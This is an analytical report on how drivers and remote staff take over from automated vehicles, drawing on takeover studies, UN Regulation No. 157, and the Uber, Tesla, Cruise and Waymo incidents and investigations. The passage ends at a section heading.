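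The British experiment supports this too. Its eye-tracking data showed that drivers seldom checked their mirrors after the request and looked mainly at the road ahead and the speedometer. Many also began to drive without fully stopping what they had been doing. At UCL, only 12% of the drivers playing on a handheld phone and 16% of those watching a film fully stopped first, while about nine in ten magazine readers put the magazine away. The Department for Transport suggests that phone users took over faster because they did not stop their activity first. Its averages support this only weakly, since handheld phone users were the slowest group at both sites. But the measured takeover times did count people as driving while a game was still running beside them.

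Takeover time alone was also a misleading measure of safety in a study of drivers woken from sleep. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, let 24 sleep-deprived volunteers nap in a simulator and then gave them 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel. Drivers in the lightest stage of sleep took clearly longer to respond than those who were already awake. For drivers in deeper sleep, the delay was statistically uncertain, but they made more driving errors afterwards.

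The Delft data are harder to interpret because every driver had the same seven seconds to take over, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of responding early from the benefit of having more time left. Liang and colleagues found that the best takeovers left five or six seconds to spare, which means those drivers responded within one or two seconds. They also warn that drivers who respond within three seconds are often hasty, but their evidence is mainly that these drivers asked for a slightly longer buffer.

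### Do simulator results apply on the road?

Drivers may respond less urgently in a simulator than in traffic because nobody can get hurt. Eriksson and Stanton tested this by repeating a simulator experiment on real roads with a matched group of drivers. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* reports that control transitions were on average about 30% faster on the road. The requests in both settings were non-urgent, so the comparison shows how soon people take the wheel when they can choose their moment, not how well they would avoid a crash.

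Liang and colleagues calculate an even shorter average time, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. These drivers were probably supervising test vehicles and expecting trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how fast someone playing Tetris would react. Simulators are often the only ethical way to study dangerous situations. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that some scenarios could never be performed safely in the real world, but accepts that drivers may underestimate their speed in a simulator.

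A more serious problem is that drivers in experiments expect a request. The Delft drivers received nine requests, each within a minute of the automation starting, and the British drivers practised before their eight trips. Schnebelen and colleagues gave each person only one critical request, which is closer to real use, but those drivers had also practised the handover shortly before. Someone who owns such a car might go for weeks without a request. Expecting one probably makes experimental times too short, while the absence of danger makes them too long. Road trials do not remove the bias from expectation, since volunteers in a test car presumably know that a request is coming.

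### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand". When the system is working normally, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car issues the demand with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks, it must do so on detection.
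2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down but normally may not stop, and it shuts off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens.
3. Within four seconds the car escalates the warning, which must now include a vibration or similar physical signal.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", ten seconds after the demand at the earliest. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally slowing by no more than 4 metres per second every second. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

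The driver can still take over while the car is stopping, but must steer with enough force, hold the wheel while braking or accelerating, or hold the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver qualifies as attentive if they are looking at the road or mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed at driving.

In an emergency, the car acts without waiting for the driver to take over. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. Faced with such a risk, the car must brake as hard as necessary and may swerve. It may also delay giving up control until the danger has passed. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

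These provisions come from the version in force since January 2023. Its first four supplements do not appear to have changed the transition demand, judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). A fifth, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

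### Does the rule protect slow drivers?

Under the rule, a working car must wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop. The Department for Transport describes this as giving the driver ten seconds to take control, but the driver also has the time the car takes to brake. From 130 km/h, braking at the normal limit takes another nine seconds, so the driver has about 19 seconds before the car is stationary, during which it travels about 520 metres. From 60 km/h, the total is about 14 seconds.

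The British results suggest that roughly 6% of takeovers after reading a magazine would take more than ten seconds. Drivers at UCL took 4.33 seconds on average after reading one, with a standard deviation of 3.39. The estimate assumes a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, with that mean and standard deviation. Its median is 3.4 seconds, close to the measured 3.5. If everyone were 30% faster on a real road, the share above ten seconds would fall to about 2%. Both percentages are only indications, because the true distribution had more than one peak and these drivers had no ten-second deadline to hurry them.

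If the car is in working order, the rule works reasonably well even with slow drivers, because it does not depend on them. A driver who needed 24 seconds to take over would find that the car had already stopped. The drawback is that a car will occasionally stop on a motorway. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach a hard shoulder, but slower ones may stop where they are, with traffic behind them.

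The rules are looser for drivers who fall asleep. The car must monitor signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movement, but it may rely on signs up to 30 seconds old. It can then warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it must issue a transition demand, and it waits at least ten more seconds before it begins to stop. A sleeping driver could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car starts to slow down.

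Slow drivers are least protected when the car fails severely. Under the United Nations regulation, a car that can no longer meet the requirements after such a failure need only aim to enable a safe handover. No minimum time applies, and the driver may be the last safeguard. Ten seconds is also short for a comfortable takeover. The line Liang and colleagues fitted to their drivers' preferences implies that a ten-second budget satisfies only people who take over within about 4.5 seconds.

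The regulation does less about drivers who respond quickly but badly. In Schnebelen and colleagues' scenario, a car that complied with it would have had to stop by itself behind the stationary vehicle. But a driver who took the wheel, glanced ahead and steered left would have met the conditions for taking over, which would have switched off the lane keeping system. The regulation allows but does not require the car to reduce or suppress steering that is about to cause a collision. Requiring this of cars whose sensors cover the next lane would target the most common collision in that experiment. The ban on entertainment during a takeover request also applies only to the car's own screens, so it would not have stopped the game of Tetris on a driver's phone.

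## Drivers who supervised too late or overrode wrongly: Uber and Tesla

Regulation No. 157 gives drivers a warning and at least ten seconds to respond, as long as the car is working properly. A driver supervising the automation has no such guarantee and may have to spot the danger unaided. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona.

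The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. One backup driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat at the wheel. She could take control immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

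| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; software classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle, still stationary | |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the next lane | |
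| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the "bicycle" would ride along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; began a one-second delay | |
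| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turned the wheel, which switched off the automation |
| 0 | Impact at 63 km/h | |
| 0.7 after | | Braked |

The car was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected Herzberg, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept a classification long enough to predict movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators regularly encountered people doing so.

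Uber's software held back the brakes for one second in an emergency, to avoid braking violently for false alarms. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

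Removing only the one-second delay would not have helped much. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and it had only 1.2. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h. If full permitted braking had been available at once, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. Uber later removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast.

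### The last moment to brake

Police tests showed that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. Shortly before the crash it was travelling at about 19.2 metres per second, so its braking distance was

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.2^2}{2\times 9.0}\approx 20.5\ \text{metres.}$$

The car covered its last 20.5 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so full braking had to begin at least that long before impact for the car to stop short of Herzberg. The operator looked up at about that point. Braking later could still have reduced the impact speed, but she needed time to react and only managed to turn the wheel.

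The NTSB put the deadline earlier, at 3.5 seconds after the first detection, or 2.1 seconds before impact. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. At 2.1 seconds before impact, the car was about 40 metres away and needed only about 22 metres to stop.

If a driver took 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes took another 0.2 seconds to engage, the driver would have had to notice Herzberg about 2.8 seconds before impact. She had entered the lane next to the car's more than a second earlier. Streetlights lit her path, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it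 less severe.

Uber had also removed or weakened several other safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it could have done | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | Braked more than 4 seconds before impact, according to Uber's simulation of a later version | It discarded her earlier positions and did not expect her to cross there |
| Volvo's collision warning | Alerted the operator 2.5 seconds before impact | Uber switched it off during automated driving |
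| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Braked 1.4 seconds before impact | Uber switched it off during automated driving |
| A second operator | Watched the road, or reminded the first operator to do so | Uber had moved to one operator per car about five months earlier |

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. But the British centre Thatcham Research also tested the same car model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

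Uber switched these systems off because its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to prioritize the commands so that both systems could run together.

### Who was to blame?

The operator had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On the previous lap, one glance on the same stretch of road lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not.

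Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the nearest human for the failures of a system that human barely controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a "moral crumple zone" the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and obscures the part its designers and managers played.

According to Elish, this happens because automation spreads control among many people and machines, while responsibility stays with the person at the controls. US aviation rules make the pilot the final authority over an aircraft. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, under the rules only the pilot has failed. In Elish's example, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the plane's speed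 sensors, the autopilot handed over to confused pilots, and American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became public, investigators had already spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning. In Tempe, by contrast, video of the operator looking down appeared within days. The police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator.

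The prosecution largely followed the pattern Elish described. In 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

The main argument against treating the operator as a scapegoat is that watching the road was her job. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and it banned phone use at the wheel. Arizona law also prohibited drivers from watching video. When Elish wrote, it was still unclear whether the operator had been looking at her phone or at the car's touch screen; the NTSB later settled the question. The operator did have little effective control in the final second, as Elish describes, but that was because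 she had not been watching. A few seconds earlier, she had a clear view, working brakes and enough time.

Uber, however, had much more control over whether a typical operator would keep watching. Long periods of uneventful monitoring make people complacent, as Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier, and the NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of such complacency. Uber rarely checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, but it still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the rest, yet during the same period it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. After the crash, it went back to two and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

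The operator deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case left out Uber, whose decisions had made her attention so critical. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. In the *John S. McCain* investigation, completed the same year, the board named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, and the same reasoning would have put Uber's oversight ahead of the operator's inattention in Tempe.

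### Tesla's Autopilot and inattentive drivers

One distracted operator is weak evidence of how well people supervise automation in general. Tesla's Autopilot provides more evidence because ordinary drivers have used it in about two million cars in the United States. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times.

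The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, as Fortune (2024) recounts. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups:

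- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145 crashes, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111 crashes, the driver appears to have switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car left the road.

The 467 crashes do not include another 75 that involved an early version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists those 75 separately.

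For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, at least ten seconds in 19, and less than two seconds in only eight. Most of these drivers therefore had time to brake or swerve, but few did so early enough. In 82% of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

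These drivers met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged but still did not pay enough attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that encouraged drivers to trust it. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. The NTSB had already found inattention and overreliance on automation in two Level 2 crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect when drivers disengage.

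The crash counts show that the Tempe operator's lapse was not unusual, because ordinary drivers without her training also failed to respond to hazards in plain view. But the counts leave out every time a driver stepped in successfully, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. They also miss some crashes, since Tesla's cars mainly report those severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices.

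### What the recall changed

Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 and changed the software in five ways. It enlarged some warnings and moved them higher on the screen. It also monitored drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week. An optional fifth change dealt with accidental steering overrides.

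NHTSA opened a new inquiry into these changes on the day it closed the first investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla that May, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the recall software |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in the car's path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
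| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crash types is almost identical, which suggests that the recall did not eliminate any of them. Twenty crashes are too few to show more, and no one can tell whether crashes became rarer without knowing the distance driven. NHTSA's testers also covered the camera that watches the driver and found no change in when the warnings began after the update.

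More recent crashes show that some drivers still stop supervising. In October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on a California freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. If his account is correct, the car failed to keep him awake and then failed to stop for an obvious hazard.

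Automation can also create a hazard by stopping. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025 that came to light in 2026. One Tesla stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway at about 9:25 p.m., and a lorry knocked it into another lorry. The other stopped on an Arizona freeway just after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died, and Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that driver assistance was active.

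Nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell why the cars stopped, because Tesla had the descriptions of both crashes redacted as confidential business information. The software may have reacted to a false alarm, or it may have stopped because the driver was not responding. If it was a false alarm and the driver was awake, the remedy was to press the accelerator and move off, but no override could have helped a driver who was asleep or ill, and the car needed a safer place to stop.

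### When the override causes the crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Federal investigators confirmed the local police's finding that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (McClenagan, *Preliminary NTSB findings*, 2026). He had pressed the accelerator all the way down, and the car reached more than 70 miles per hour (113 km/h) (ABC13 Houston, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*, 2026). He faces a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla (KPRC AM 950, *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash*, 2026).

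The override worked as designed, since the car accelerated when the driver pressed the accelerator. Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) notes that the preliminary findings support Tesla's position that the driver caused the crash. But they do not establish whether he meant to accelerate or was aiming for the brake. If he was aiming for the brake, that would raise a question about the design, because a driver who has not used the pedals for some time may be more likely to press the wrong one. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and NHTSA is also investigating.

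The 111 accidental Autosteer cases involve a less obvious kind of harmful override. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but stopped steering itself. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. These drivers probably thought that Autosteer was still steering when nobody was, which is the reverse of the mode confusion on *Manawanui*.

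An accidental steering override needs to be more obvious to the driver. Tesla's optional change makes such an override switch off the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably. However, Tesla left the option off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, criticised the company for offering a remedy that was not switched on. Other manufacturers' systems avoided much of the problem by pausing lane-keeping while the driver steered and then resuming it automatically.

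The Texas crash is harder to design against. A rule that a machine must immediately obey its driver relies on the driver being right, and it would have required the Tesla to do what it did. But a rule that let the car ignore the accelerator would also be dangerous, because pressing that pedal could have moved the two stationary Teslas out of the way of traffic. Checking every command before carrying it out would also take time. Uber delayed its car's braking by a second to guard against false alarms, when little more than a second remained before the crash.

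A better rule would let the driver take over immediately but limit how much harm the driver's commands could do. Braking and small steering corrections should take effect without a check. If the driver floors the accelerator, the car could move off at once but cap its speed a little above the local limit until the driver confirms with a separate action. That would still let a driver escape from a freeway lane, and it would have prevented the Katy driver from reaching 113 km/h on a street with a lower limit. The crash might still have happened, and a car can kill someone at much lower speeds. The car might also have the wrong speed limit for the road, so the driver would need a quick way to overrule the cap.

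## Remote staff who acted too late or gave the wrong answer

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, and the person who can help if it runs into trouble may be in another state. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped for a fraction of a second and then dragged her about six metres. The staff who were supposed to help the car were in Scottsdale, Arizona.

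Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*, describes a control room where remote assistants suggested routes to stuck cars but did not drive them. Each assistant sat at three screens for ten hours a day. They also monitored cars with human drivers and told a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or began to blink slowly.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned as part of a regulatory filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and the firm is known for working with defendants, as Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre on internet law, points out. The report's timings are probably sound because they come from the car's cameras and sensors. Its opinion that a human driver would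 probably also have hit the woman deserves more caution.

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

The woman had stepped into a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent reconstructed what the Cruise car did next:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
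|---|---|
| 2.9 before | Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; last moment at which braking could have avoided her |
| 0.25 before | Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 after | Car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 after | Car moves off again |
| 3.8 after | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
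| 5.8 after | Car detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | Car comes to its final stop |

The car moved off again because its software had wrongly placed the impact on the side of the car. The software locates an impact using the positions of the objects it was tracking just beforehand. In this case it relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the lidar detected little of the woman except one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

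A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. The car moved off to reach a minimal risk condition, although staying stopped would have been much safer for the woman underneath.

The car reached about 12 km/h. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 30 metres or a full block to find a safe place to stop. This one stopped after six metres only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The car never detected after the impact that a person was underneath it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

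### Why no remote command could have arrived in time

The car sent Cruise two video clips in the first few minutes. According to Luu's published notes on the law firm's report, the first was a low-resolution clip with sound, covering the three seconds after impact. The second arrived about three minutes later. It was clearer and ran for 14 seconds but did not show the dragging.

A clip of the first three seconds cannot be complete until three seconds after impact, and by then the car had been moving again for more than a second. Suppose that an agent was watching, grasped the danger as soon as the clip arrived and had a button that could stop the car. Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Adding the delays from the remote-driving example at the start, which were 0.15 seconds each way for the link and 0.2 seconds for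 the car to respond, gives

$$3.0+0.15+(2.0\ \text{to}\ 3.0)+0.15+0.2=5.5\ \text{to}\ 6.5\ \text{seconds.}$$

The car began to stop by itself at 5.8 seconds, so even this very alert agent would have made almost no difference.

Mathews describes the clip as live. If every frame reached Scottsdale as the car recorded it, the first three seconds of the estimate drop out, and the command takes effect 2.5 to 3.5 seconds after impact. That could have spared the woman much of the dragging, but the car would still have moved off first. Preventing that would have required a command to take effect within 1.83 seconds of impact, which is less than the reaction time alone.

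What the agents saw is still unclear. Cruise did not interview them until more than a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one agent remembered seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood of the Cruise car and hearing the bumps, and another remembered that the car "was already pulling over". In Exponent's reconstruction, however, the pedestrian landed on the hood of the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel learned about these two agents only after Cruise's mass layoffs, and neither would talk to the firm.

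Messages between Cruise managers also appear to conflict. Luu quotes one manager who wrote that the first remote session showed the car stopped beside the Nissan before it drove forward. Luu also quotes another who reported that the car had moved before the remote staff connected. Both can be true if the session began with a recording of the seconds before anyone was watching.

Faster video would help a little, but changing what the remote person has to decide would help more. A person hundreds of kilometres away would struggle to stop a car within two seconds, but is well placed to judge whether a stationary one may move. If the software had held the car still after the collision until an agent had looked at the scene, a slow answer would only have kept the lane blocked for longer. The software could have followed this rule without identifying exactly what the car had hit, because its collision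 response already treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

Once the car had stopped, the remote staff were useful in this way. Emergency crews repeatedly told them to power the car down and make sure it would not move, then freed the woman with heavy rescue tools.

### What Cruise told its regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. One engineer had worked it out from the remote assistance data and told colleagues in a 3:45 a.m. post. Yet Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan.

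Cruise briefed several authorities that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, rather than describe it themselves. Quinn Emanuel found that they played the video or tried to, but never mentioned the dragging aloud, and that a bad internet connection probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video uninterrupted and asked about it.

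At the meeting with NHTSA, an official asked whether remote staff could detect a trapped pedestrian, and whether the sensors could. A Cruise director answered yes to both, according to notes of the meeting. He may have been thinking of the period after the final stop, but his answer about the sensors was misleading because the car had not tracked the woman once she was underneath it.

Three official documents give the regulators' side: the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), and NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which the agency signed in September 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reported the commission's penalty.

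| Regulator | What Cruise left out at first | When Cruise supplied it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The dragging, in both its one-day and its ten-day written reports | Video the same afternoon; written account on 3 November | $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting |
| California DMV | Any movement after the first stop | 13 October | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October |
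| California Public Utilities Commission | The pull-over, in a telephone briefing | 19 October | $112,500 penalty, or $7,500 for each of 15 days |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about what happened in their meeting. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel could not be certain which video Cruise had played but thought it was probably the full one.

Quinn Emanuel also concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But that November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the three-year deferred prosecution agreement,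 under which Cruise paid a $500,000 fine.

The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, although a company may settle for commercial reasons. In Cruise's favour, it sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the first written report, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dragging. But the form explicitly asked for "post-crash details", and although Cruise had left the report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, the lawyer who approved it did. Even if Cruise did not intend to hide the dragging, whether regulators got the information they needed to judge the cars' safety depended on a video playing properly.

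### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and remain stopped. An empty robotaxi run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo was coming the other way and correctly stopped.

A car with an automated driving system sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes these events, partly from video evidence.

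Almost every step that failed in San Francisco worked here. The car detected the hazard, stopped and requested remote help. The agent had the authority to answer, the link carried the answer, and the car accepted it. There was no deadline, because the car could stay stopped for as long as the bus did. In the terms used for reactor operators, the chance of running out of time, $P_t$, was close to zero, and the failure came entirely from a wrong judgement, the chance of which is $P_c$.

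Why the agent got it wrong is not yet known. The NTSB has published the wording of the question and the answer but not what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at it or what training the agent had. It was a clear, dry morning in daylight, so darkness and rain were not to blame. A few other explanations seem plausible:

- If the agent saw a still image, it may have caught the lights between flashes. The stop arms should still have been visible.
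- Three cars drove past the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car, and one of them may have blocked the camera's view.
- Another car passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car just before the agent replied. Moving traffic may have suggested that the bus was not loading.
- The agent may simply have misread the question or pressed the wrong button.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a clearer picture would fix the first two but not the last. The NTSB's account was still marked preliminary in September 2026, and the final report may not appear for some time. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months.

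Five human drivers who could see the bus directly also passed it illegally, so poor judgement about school buses is not limited to remote staff. But those drivers were doing several things at once and may have been in a hurry, while the remote agent had been asked a single question about the bus.

### How much an answer should be able to do

The agent only gave advice and did not order the car to pass the bus, but the car treated "No" as permission to go. The automation's cautious default had been right, and the agent's answer made the car less safe.

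A wrong "Yes" only keeps the car waiting until the bus leaves, but a wrong "No" sends it past a bus that children may be running towards. The system should therefore make a wrong "No" much harder to give than a wrong "Yes".

A second agent could confirm every "No" to catch mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents answer questions about 1,000 buses with active signals and wrongly say "No" for one in 100, so ten cars pass illegally. If the second agent makes mistakes at the same rate and independently of the first, the expected number falls to 0.1. But if both look at the same unclear image and the second repeats the first's mistake half the time, five cars still pass. A second check helps much more when the agent sees a new image or a different camera angle.

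Waymo could also make the car keep waiting as long as its own software indicates that the signals may be active, whatever the agent answers. Some cars would then wait behind buses that had merely broken down. That is tolerable for a single car, but long waits become a problem when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

In October 2025, NHTSA began looking into Waymo cars passing school buses, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin incident followed in January, and the school district reported another incident two days later. If the December update made the car stop in Austin, then the update worked and the human's wrong answer overrode it. A software recall cannot fix that kind of mistake unless it also changes how much the car relies on the human's answer.

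According to Koopman, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though the figure depends on how many buses each group met. Whatever the true ratio, the refusal is hard to defend, because Waymo had already tried and failed to fix the problem and could have avoided it at little cost by parking its cars for a few hours a day.

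The incidents became known largely because cameras on Austin's buses record passing vehicles. When a wrong remote answer causes no crash, there is no damage to report, so cities without such cameras probably have cases that nobody outside the company knows about.

### When remote staff act only after a collision

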